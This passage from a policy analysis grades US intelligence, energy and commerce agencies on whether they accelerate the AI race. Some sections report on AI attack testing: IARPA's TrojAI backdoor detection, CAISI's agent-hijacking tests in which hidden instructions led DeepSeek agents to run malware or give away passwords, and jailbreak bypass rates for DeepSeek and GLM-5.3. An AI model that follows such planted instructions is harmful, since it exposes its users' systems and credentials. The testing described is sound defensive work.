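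*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency denies slowing AI. But according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. Such a request would be compatible with not slowing AI in general, so the denial doesn't rule it out.

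If the report is right, the pause protects the public. Hospitals and banks need years to replace old encryption, and attackers can't steal a method for breaking it if companies haven't developed one. But the pause may protect the NSA's own access as well. Some of its targets presumably use the old encryption, and they would replace it sooner if companies published a way to break it. A pause by private companies would also preserve any lead the agency's mathematicians have.

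A case from the 1970s suggests that one act of secrecy can both protect the public and preserve a country's advantage. IBM engineers discovered a powerful method of attack, already known to the NSA, while designing the Data Encryption Standard, which banks later used for decades. They built the standard to resist the attack, which made the public safer, and kept the method secret after talks with the NSA. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that the United States would have lost its advantage over other countries in cryptography if IBM had published the method. Academics didn't publish it until around 1990. The NSA had also persuaded IBM that a shorter key was good enough, and in 1998 a private group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found such a key in 56 hours.

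The December warning is the best evidence that the NSA isn't only protecting its access. Foreign governments can read the warning too, and every one that upgrades becomes harder to spy on. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies consulted the government about "what to disclose and when", so the timing was partly the government's choice. The pause most likely served both defense and spying. Congress's intelligence committees could find out more by asking whether the pause has an end date tied to the upgrades, whether the NSA received the companies' unfinished results, and whether the agency's own researchers stopped too.

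VandeHei makes a bigger claim, that the NSA closely examines unreleased models and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it. If he is right, the government already has an informal version of the blocking power that Amodei proposed, without the listed grounds, court review or appeals. The June order gives it no such power, but a company that watched the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic might treat a request from a Pentagon agency as a command.

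The record of stopping dangerous models, normally the strongest evidence of a defensive mandate, can't count for much here because nobody has said which models were stopped or why. Officials may have delayed a model because it was too good at hacking, or because its maker was out of favor.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. Congress created the position in 2004, after the September 11 attacks, to make the agencies share what they knew. The director shapes their budgets and priorities, but the NSA takes orders from the defense secretary.

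On October 4, Trump announced that Clayton would also lead a new Super Intelligence Force. He told the force to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, so the report is due in early or mid-February 2027, depending on when the count began. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) states the force's aim in its title.

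The force adopted its charter in mid-October and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The force is less of a regulator than this suggests. It can gather reports, coordinate agencies and advise the president, who can then use his existing powers over contracts, exports and federal staff. A president can't create a licensing power by setting up a task force. If a company ignored the demand for incident reports, the government would need an existing law to punish it.

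Clayton's closeness to the president still matters. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy as well as intelligence. In his December statement on encryption, he called cooperation with the companies essential to both "America's commercial leadership and our national security". Someone with both goals may be able to get a real danger taken seriously in the White House. He may also be reluctant to publicize one that would hurt an American company.

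Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, wrote in *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that the task force exists to keep the United States ahead in the global AI race and to protect the public's interests. Those aims conflict whenever a test would delay a release. The February report should show which aim the task force puts first.

### Grading the NSA

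The NSA's AI Security Center, the outside partner's likely contact, has a mixed result on the mandate test. Its own job is protective: it finds and counters weaknesses in AI systems. But it reports indirectly to a director who also runs interception and Cyber Command, and he can send its findings to those operations or to protective work. A second presidential directive of June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, pushes the agency toward fielding AI. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), agencies must rapidly adopt the most advanced models and give them to soldiers and "intelligence professionals". The same memorandum requires systems that people can control and directs the center to help companies secure their data centers.

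The usual next step is to check the budget and the managers' performance measures, but both are secret. The government publishes total spending on national intelligence, but not the NSA's budget or how it is split between interception and protection. The grade therefore rests on the agency's tasks, reporting line and record.

The NSA does better on comparisons with China, at least in what it publishes. In February 2024 it and other agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had gained access to American power, water and transport systems, and explained how to find and remove them. The December call for better encryption also paired a threat with a fix. If officials did ask companies to pause because China might steal their results, they used a comparison to argue for caution, which is rare. The memorandum's promise of "technological overmatch against every adversary" covers the whole government,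 so it doesn't distinguish the NSA from any other agency. The center is defensive on this test, but the interception side can't be graded because it publishes no comparisons.

Secrecy harms the assessment most on compute. The NSA runs large data centers and has a cloud contract with Amazon worth up to $10 billion, but its number of AI chips is classified. If roughly 40,000 people work there and a tenth of them use a model at once, those 4,000 users need about 2,000 chips by the earlier estimate, which is below the range for frontier compute. However, software that reads intercepted messages around the clock could need many times more, and the June memorandum orders high-security computing facilities "to run future AI systems at scale". The center therefore gets no grade on this test, which counts as race-accelerating under the default rule.

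These results allow joint testing but rule out lending staff, taking money or supporting new powers. Since nobody outside the NSA can tell whether it trains models, the partner should keep its own test questions private.

Three changes would improve the grades. The center's head could report to someone with no role in interception. A written rule could require the agency to report every flaw it finds with an early model directly to the software's maker. The agency could also tell the congressional intelligence committees what share of its AI computing goes to testing, which would reveal no targets.

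### The Director's office, the CIA and IARPA

The Director's office gets a mixed grade on its mandate, because the Super Intelligence Force has to both study risks and prevent too much regulation. It also gets a mixed grade on comparisons, because its annual threat assessment warns about specific Chinese abilities, but Clayton's public statements about AI put American leadership first. The office isn't known to run frontier compute, but it helps set the budgets of agencies that may, so mixed is the safest provisional grade on compute too.

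Under those grades, a safety group could lend someone to the office. An easier first step is to send evidence to the force before its February deadline, while it is still consulting public interest groups. The whole office needs a new grade once the report is out.

The CIA gathers intelligence from human sources, analyzes it, and carries out covert operations. It keeps secret how much of its AI work serves each purpose. Its behavior during the missile gap earned it a defensive grade for 1960, but that grade no longer applies because the agency's leaders and technology have completely changed. It rents computing from several large cloud companies under a contract signed in 2020, but doesn't publish a breakdown of how it uses that computing. The CIA therefore gets no grade on any test, and outsiders should share only warnings with it.

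The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is easier to assess because much of its research is public. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and pays outside teams to work on hard problems, as DARPA does for the military. Its TrojAI program addressed hidden "backdoors", which make a model misbehave only when it meets a secret trigger. For instance, a sticker on a stop sign might make a car's vision system read the sign as a speed limit. IARPA gave research teams large sets of models, about half of them sabotaged, and asked the teams to identify the sabotaged ones.

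| Unit | Mandate | Comparisons | Compute | Most committing partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA AI Security Center | Mixed | Defensive | No grade | Joint testing |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed, provisionally | Placing staff |
| CIA | No grade | No grade | No grade | Sharing warnings |
| IARPA programs like TrojAI | Defensive | Defensive | Defensive | Taking money |

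IARPA's grades cover its programs that detect faults, but it also runs programs to make spying more effective. The TrojAI work earns a defensive grade on comparisons because it begins with a threat, sabotage by a model's supplier, and is research into how to detect it. Its grades would be good enough to justify backing new legal powers, but a research program doesn't need such powers. A researcher considering IARPA funding should ask to keep the right to publish. Intelligence agencies will be among the first to use a reliable backdoor detector, and some will use it to approve models faster. If the method is public, hospitals and banks can use it too.

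## Applying the tests to the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy publishes much more about its AI work than the intelligence agencies do. Anyone can read the order behind its main program, follow the budget debate in Congress and look up many of the projects that use its computers. The department is still hard to classify because it does civilian science and also builds nuclear weapons, partly with shared software.

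### Science laboratories and weapons laboratories

The department owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one of them. Most of the laboratories do civilian research. Argonne and Oak Ridge have the largest computers open to outside scientists. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia design and maintain nuclear warheads for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

Congress created the NNSA in a 1999 law, after a spying scandal at Los Alamos, and made it partly independent of the rest of the department. Under that law it keeps the warheads safe and reliable, stays able to design and make new ones, and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. Weapons get most of the money. For 2026 the administration requested about $25 billion for weapons work and $2.3 billion for nonproliferation.

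### The Genesis Mission order

President Trump created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 through *Executive Order 14363*. The order describes the country as in a race for technological dominance and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for anyone worried about races. Its scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 captured papers showed that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat is the only physicist known to have left the project for that reason.

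The order requires an American Science and Security Platform, which joins the laboratories' supercomputers and rented cloud computing to federal scientific data. Researchers are to use it to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that plan experiments, some of which robots would carry out. The energy secretary got a series of deadlines:

| Days after the order | Date in 2026 | Task |
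|---|---|---|
| 60 | January 23 | List at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 90 | February 22 | Identify the computers available, including industry's |
| 120 | March 24 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data |
| 240 | July 22 | Review the laboratories' ability to run robotic experiments |
| 270 | August 21 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |

The security provisions cover classified information, suppliers, cybersecurity, export controls and the vetting of outside users. They protect the data and machines from spies and thieves. None of them requires anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The secretary's annual report to the president must cover the platform's status, users, scientific results and partnerships, but need not cover faults or accidents.

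### A year of results and a small budget

The department published the Genesis Mission's first 26 challenges on February 12 (Zhang, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, 2026). By its first anniversary, the mission had 33 challenges and 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). One project applies AI to designing, licensing and running nuclear power plants. Another aims to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electric grid in 24 hours.

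The challenges also include security work, such as detecting biological threats early and designing weapons faster, as Burt (2026) reported from the mission's July summit in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*.

Congress has offered less money than the announcements suggest. Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work, roughly four days of Anthropic's recent spending on computing. The department is operating on stopgap funding at 2026 levels, which expires on December 11.

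Some of the earlier money may not have been new. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood argues that the department relabeled existing research budgets as Genesis funding. His examples include $79 million for a long-running scientific computing program and $16 million for a fusion experiment, both in a $320 million package from December 2025. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Lockwood's description can't apply to the whole package, which drew partly on the 2025 tax law, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*. But insofar as he is right, the mission has accelerated research less than its funding totals imply, because relabeling existing work doesn't speed it up.

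Companies have promised the department $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, more than five times the Senate figure. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that have signed agreements. The department's weapons experts also test models from some of these companies for nuclear risks. Carrigan's findings about such double roles are a warning, especially since the department relies on the companies' gifts.

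### The machines

This table lists the department's main AI machines. The third column converts each chip count into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, using the manufacturers' figures for 16-bit arithmetic, so it is only a rough guide.

| Machine and laboratory | AI chips | Equivalent in H100s | Provider or owner | State in late 2026 | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | 37,632 AMD | 14,000 | Department | Running since 2022 | Scientists who win time with a proposal |
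| Aurora, Argonne | 63,744 Intel | 53,000 | Department | Open since January 2025 | Scientists who win time with a proposal |
| El Capitan, Livermore | 44,544 AMD | 44,000 | NNSA | Running | Weapons laboratories, mostly on classified work |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | About 10,000 AMD | 25,000 | Partnership with AMD, Oracle and HPE | Running | Laboratory scientists and partners |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia | 25,000 | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | In development | Genesis researchers |
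| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia | 250,000 or more | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | In development | Genesis researchers |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | Not announced | Unknown | Department, built by HPE and AMD | Planned for about 2028 | Scientists who win time with a proposal |
| Mission and Vision, Los Alamos | Not announced | Unknown | NNSA | Planned | Weapons staff on Mission, open research on Vision |

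Lux entered the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers at number 14 in November (Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026)). It is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal with AMD. Under the plan announced in October 2025, the department would host the machines, the companies would supply equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing time. Ownership is therefore a poor guide to control here. Arena Physica, a private company, plans to train its next model of electromagnetic fields on Lux but hasn't disclosed how much computing time it will get (EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026)).

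Public information about the Argonne systems is less settled. ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, a page from Argonne's computing center, describes both as in early stages of development. Lockwood lists Solstice with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but gentic.news reports that Nvidia's Ian Buck said it uses the newer Vera Rubin generation. Buck also put its speed at 5,000 exaflops, or 5 × 10^21 operations a second. Divided among 100,000 chips, that is 50 times the speed the compute test uses for an H100. Most of the difference comes from counting far less precise arithmetic, so Buck's figure is unsuitable for the training formula. For the Los Alamos pair, NNSA (2026) names HPE as the builder and Vera Rubin as the chip.

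Under the compute test, a system with more than 32,000 H100-class chips counts as frontier compute. Solstice would pass easily and could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. El Capitan already passes. Aurora nominally passes, though most AI software runs better on other companies' chips. Lux and Equinox fall in the uncertain range below the threshold.

None of these machines is known to have trained a general frontier model. In 2023 researchers trained a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 of Frontier's chips, but only long enough to measure the training's efficiency. Argonne's AuroraGPT project has trained much smaller models for science. Solstice may come closer, because Nvidia announced in October 2025 that researchers would use it to train frontier and reasoning models for open science. These would be very capable scientific models rather than a general assistant for the public, though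 a model that reasons well about science will probably reason well about other things.

Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* says the company will secure the compute for the department's first open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) and train it. These machines are not the announced source of computing. The laboratories will supply data and practice tasks and judge the results. Arcee's largest earlier model uses about 13 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. If Genesis-Science-1 is similar, it will be well below the frontier.

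Running another developer's frontier model takes fewer chips. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos machine with 2,560 Nvidia chips, for all three weapons laboratories to use. At the rate calculated earlier, those chips could serve about 5,000 people at once.

### Testing models for nuclear risks

A company can't properly test whether its model could help somebody build a nuclear bomb. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, so a company's ordinary staff aren't allowed to see the correct answers. The NNSA has the answers, people cleared to read them, and computers to run the test on.

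In April 2024 NNSA staff began questioning Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret setting. An October 2024 presidential memorandum then told the department to develop fast, systematic tests of nuclear and radiological risks, some of them classified. (A later president can withdraw such a memorandum, so its survival is worth checking.) Anthropic described the most detailed public result in August 2025, a filter that looks for dangerous conversations:

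1. NNSA experts spent about a year probing Claude for worrying answers.
2. They wrote a list of signs that separate weapons work from harmless talk about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept it general enough to share with engineers.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations.
4. The company tried it on hundreds of artificial prompts and shared the results with the NNSA.

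The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. This is a good start, but a few hundred prompts can't rule out a small rate of false alarms. If 200 of them were harmless (an assumed number), the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 false alarms in a million conversations. Artificial prompts may also be easier to classify than real ones. After Anthropic deployed the classifier, it caught the company's own testers, who didn't know about it, but also wrongly flagged people discussing news from the Middle East.

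These figures measure the filter's performance. The NNSA's findings on Claude's own ability to help a bomb-maker remain secret, so outsiders can't tell how much danger the filter prevents.

The laboratories have also looked at biological risks. In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of whether GPT-4o, using vision and voice, could help people with laboratory tasks such as growing cells and inserting genetic material into them. The study was designed to include both experts and novices, because biosecurity specialists worry more about a model that enables novices to do skilled work than about one that saves experts time. The announcement described the design but reported no results.

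Trump's February 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's products put testing of the company's models in doubt, since testers have to use the models they test. A safety group hoping to join this work should ask which companies still take part.

The NNSA also has no general power to stop a model's release. The secrecy rules might let the government block a model that produced real weapon designs, but that is uncertain. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about how hydrogen bombs work. A judge temporarily blocked the article even though its author had used public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the ban was lawful.

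### Is AI for science part of the race?

The Department of Energy describes the Genesis Mission as "AI for discovery, not automation". This kind of work plausibly differs from an arms race. If an American laboratory designs a better battery, China doesn't have to build anything in response to stay safe, and it can read the published paper. The mission's main goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade, so progress is measured against American science's own past. Releasing an open-weight model is even less like an arms race, because rivals can download it.

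Most Genesis projects look harmless by the standard that lowered missile defense's rating to "mixed." For example, a program that adjusts a particle accelerator gives nobody a reason to speed up their own work.

The opposing argument is that research ability is general. Genesis-Science-1 is supposed to modernize old code, decide which simulation to run next, recover when a tool fails and revise its approach when the evidence changes. Someone who designs warheads or trains AI models needs the same skills. Countries have used physical research equipment for weapons work before. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both for peaceful purposes. The plutonium for India's first nuclear test in 1974 came from that reactor.

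The department's plans weaken the boundary. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a Department of Energy slide deck, shows civilian and NNSA teams building the platform together. The proposed uses include designing and manufacturing for nuclear deterrence, and one team works on "AI Self Improvement". In a separate request for ideas, quoted in STM's *DOE asks for input on AI model development*, officials proposed "self-improving AI models for science". Congress had used nearly the same phrase in the 2025 tax law, which provided $150 million for the work. Officials also asked which property rights would best promote "AI dominance".

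"Self-improving" could describe a fusion model that updates itself after each experiment, which is ordinary science, or a model that designs its own successor. The second kind would speed up the whole field of AI, and the results would reach companies and weapons programs quickly. Argonne's page lists "continuous learning systems" among the team's tools, which fits the first meaning better, but the public documents don't rule out the second.

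The carry-over argument holds for general models but is weak for most of the 297 projects. Its strength also depends on how much the department adds to what companies already sell. Their models can write code and plan research, and Genesis-Science-1 will probably be weaker than the best of them. The laboratories' more distinctive contribution is their data and expert-written tasks, which any developer that gets them can use for reinforcement learning. A researcher who wants to help with AI for science without accelerating the race should therefore prefer a narrow model of one physical system to a general research agent, and should ask who may reuse the training tasks.

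### Grading the two institutions

The Genesis Mission is race-accelerating on the mandate test. Trump ordered a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization" and set deadlines for it, and managers get no credit in the annual report for preventing harm. Gil could raise the grade to mixed by funding the platform's safety team separately and giving it the power to delay a release.

The mission deserves a mixed grade on the comparisons test. The order's race language is weak evidence because it is standard in federal AI documents. The goal of doubling scientific productivity and the grid and accelerator projects would stay the same if China turned out to be a year further behind. However, the request for ideas about "AI dominance" prevents a better grade.

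The grade for compute is mixed for now, because the public project lists suggest that most computing time goes to science unrelated to a race. Solstice will need a new grade when it opens. Training a fusion plasma model on it should count as science, but training a general research model that takes up most of the machine should count as race-accelerating. The partners' share of Lux needs watching for the same reason.

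Some staff in the NNSA's weapons programs do protective work by checking warheads for aging parts and preventing unauthorized use. But Congress has also set production targets by law, including the ability to make 80 plutonium cores a year by 2030. In 2025 the agency celebrated finishing the first B61-13 bomb almost a year early, and its leaders cite Russia's and China's growing arsenals as reasons to produce more. These programs are race-accelerating on both tests. The El Capitan supercomputer mostly simulates warheads rather than training AI, but its logs are secret, so under the default rule the programs also count as race-accelerating on compute.

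The NNSA's counterterrorism and counterproliferation office, which led the early work with Anthropic, is a far better partner. It succeeds when terrorists and additional countries don't get nuclear weapons, and it uses comparisons to warn of threats. It has no frontier machine of its own but depends on the weapons laboratories' computers and experts, so the safest grade on compute is "mixed".

| Unit | Mandate | Comparisons | Compute | Most committing partnership |
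|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Race-accelerating | Mixed | Mixed, until Solstice opens | Testing systems already in use |
| NNSA weapons programs | Race-accelerating | Race-accelerating | Race-accelerating, by default | Testing systems already in use |
| NNSA counterterrorism and counterproliferation office | Defensive | Defensive | Mixed | Taking money |

The civilian laboratories also have small defensive teams that are not listed in the table. Oak Ridge opened a Center for AI Security Research in 2023 to study how attackers fool or corrupt models. Its protective mandate is enough to justify joint testing, and a partner could apply the other two tests before expanding the collaboration.

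The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would put the Energy Department as a whole in charge of mandatory testing of advanced AI. The secretary would be judging companies that supply the Genesis Mission while under orders to speed the mission up. The counterterrorism office is better suited to the nuclear tests, but its mixed grade on compute isn't good enough to justify giving it a new legal power. Congress could have that office run the tests and give the decision to an agency with no weapons program and no large computer. The law should also require the office to send its findings directly to that agency, so that the energy secretary can't hold back a result that would delay a Genesis partner.

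## Applying the tests to the Department of Commerce

Few federal offices could evaluate AI models without also buying, building or deploying them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, is the most likely candidate. The department also includes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides who abroad may buy American AI chips.

Both units belong to a department whose main job is helping American companies sell. In July 2025 President Trump ordered Commerce to assemble packages of American chips, models and software for foreign customers. A White House website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes the aim as exporting the full technology stack, "from chips to models to standards". An office that counts those sales would be race-accelerating on the mandate test, and it reports to the same secretary as the testers and the export controllers.

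### Three versions of CAISSI's mandate

The Biden administration set up the center in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rewrote the center's mandate in June 2025. The center's name changed again in autumn 2026.

| | November 2023 | June 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
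|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Main task | Help develop "standards for safety, security, and testing" | "Evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure | No new wording; NIST as a whole lists research, testing, standards and best practices |
| Risks | "Emerging AI risks" and known harms | "Demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Recent guidance covers misuse and accidents during training |
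| Companies | Provide places where researchers can test models | Act as industry's main contact in government | Existing agreements continue |
| Other countries | Work with similar institutes in allied and partner nations, including the UK's | Assess rivals' AI and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad | No new wording |

All three columns include testing, but its purpose has changed. A "demonstrable" risk is one that testers can already show, which leaves less room to study dangers that future models might pose. Under the 2025 wording, the center is also supposed to help the companies whose models it examines. Carrigan found that agencies handle this kind of dual role badly.

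The 2026 name came from an order about terminology, so the June 2025 tasks are still the best guide. The description of NIST's work in the last column comes from NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page the institute revised on September 30, 2026. The center's recent guidance is more cautious than its name. One document covers how developers should prepare for incidents while training and testing models. Another is a draft on "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with a model than without it. NIST announced the draft on November 24 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

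### Agreements, money and independence

The center can't force a company to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign, in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. Through this arrangement, the center's testers found two previously unknown flaws in 2025 in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, the flaws let the testers take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

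The center also has an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to analyze data without revealing it. These methods could let testers examine a model while keeping their questions secret. Another agreement is to evaluate models for USAi, a service through which federal agencies try out AI. Those evaluations could stop an agency from buying a bad model or help it buy a good one sooner.

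On October 28, Scale AI, a company that builds training data and evaluations, published the first test from its partnership with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test, DualChem, as 600 expert-written chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tried it on roughly 30 models, which got about half the questions right on average, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. The government chose chemistry, but Scale did much of the work, and Meta, which develops its own models, owns nearly half of Scale. A safety group should ask who can see the questions before it treats a good score as independent evidence.

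The center has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. Anthropic has recently been spending that much on computing in a little over two hours. In April 2026 the department hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the center.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could soften findings that embarrass an AI company. Supporters think closer contact with the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. The informality is also a problem, because a written reporting line would at least show who may edit or withhold a report, and Congress could question that person.

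### Has the center stopped publishing?

The same article, from November 8, says that the center has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped. But NIST's list of the center's news includes a September report on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, and the two guidance documents came out after that.

By early December the center had gone about 12 weeks without a new model report. That isn't unusual for it, since about 20 weeks passed between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. A complete halt is therefore unproven. (The news list also omits the Kimi K2 Thinking report, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a report was never published.)

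The lack of full reports on American models is more worrying. In 2024 the center and its British counterpart published results from joint tests of American models, run before the models were released. Every full model report on the list since the June 2025 renaming is about a Chinese model. American models appear in those reports as comparisons, so readers learn something about their capabilities but much less about their possible flaws. A partner should ask for at least a confidential briefing on the test results for American models.

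### The evaluations of Chinese models

Some of the center's reports don't clearly warn, support caution or set a target, because they mainly reassure readers that American models are ahead.

| Chinese model and report date | Compared with | Main result | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | Reassures about ability, warns about security |
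| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4, older DeepSeek models | Solved 40% of one set of hacking tasks; GPT-5 solved 73.5% | Reassures |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind | Reassures |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking ability similar to that of an American model from four months earlier | Warns |
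| Kimi K3, July 2026, with the UK | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | Got halfway through a simulated attack on a company | Warns |
| GLM-5.3, September 2026 | Other open-weight models | The best hacker among them | Warns |

The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, had the broadest design, with 19 public and private benchmarks. In its "agent hijacking" tests, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using American frontier models. Some of the DeepSeek agents ran malware or gave away passwords in a simulation. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

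These are useful warnings for anyone building on DeepSeek, but Lutnick drew a different lesson, announcing that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. DeepSeek did trail in hacking and software. But in the comparison table of NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, DeepSeek V3.1 scores 89.0% on a broad test of knowledge, close to GPT-5's 89.8%. The hijacking results also showed weak defenses in particular models, and a later Chinese model might not share them.

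CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on that model, which also seemed harder to hijack than other open-weight models. CAISI published this even though it complicated the secretary's message. It had also reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had found an American model to be cheaper.

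The figure of eight months comes from a statistical method that psychologists designed for school exams. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* explains that the method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, then uses the difference to estimate the model's chance of solving the task. A 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 had about a 93% chance. The center found that the American model closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro's level was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

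DeepSeek's model was only about two months behind by the company's own figures. The center attributed the difference to the choice of tests, since the model did worse on several that DeepSeek's report had left out, including private ones. The center had also committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes it harder to accuse it of picking ones that favored American models.

Other testers get broadly similar lags, at least for hacking, so the center doesn't seem to be overstating or understating the gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the center's British counterpart, UK AISI, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

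Its 2026 reports are more worrying. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten attempts to build working attacks on software. It refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but that test had only 30 questions. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a harder exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the best American models 28.5, but Kimi K3 completed all 32 once in ten tries. The simulation had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

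*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes the September report, which called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model. In the paper's own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so the comparison deserves some caution. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

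None of the six reports sets a target for American developers. The warnings would be more useful if they named a fix and an agency responsible for it, as the best security advisories do. Hospitals and software companies can still learn from them which attacks have become easier, whether or not anyone in Washington wants to race.

### How a chip license works

BIS has the power that CAISSI lacks. It can refuse. Suppose an American company wants to sell AI chips to a Chinese internet company:

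1. The seller works out whether the chip is fast enough to need a license. The main measure multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license for China. Some slower chips do too.
2. The seller checks the buyer against the Entity List, which names organizations that need a license even for many ordinary goods.
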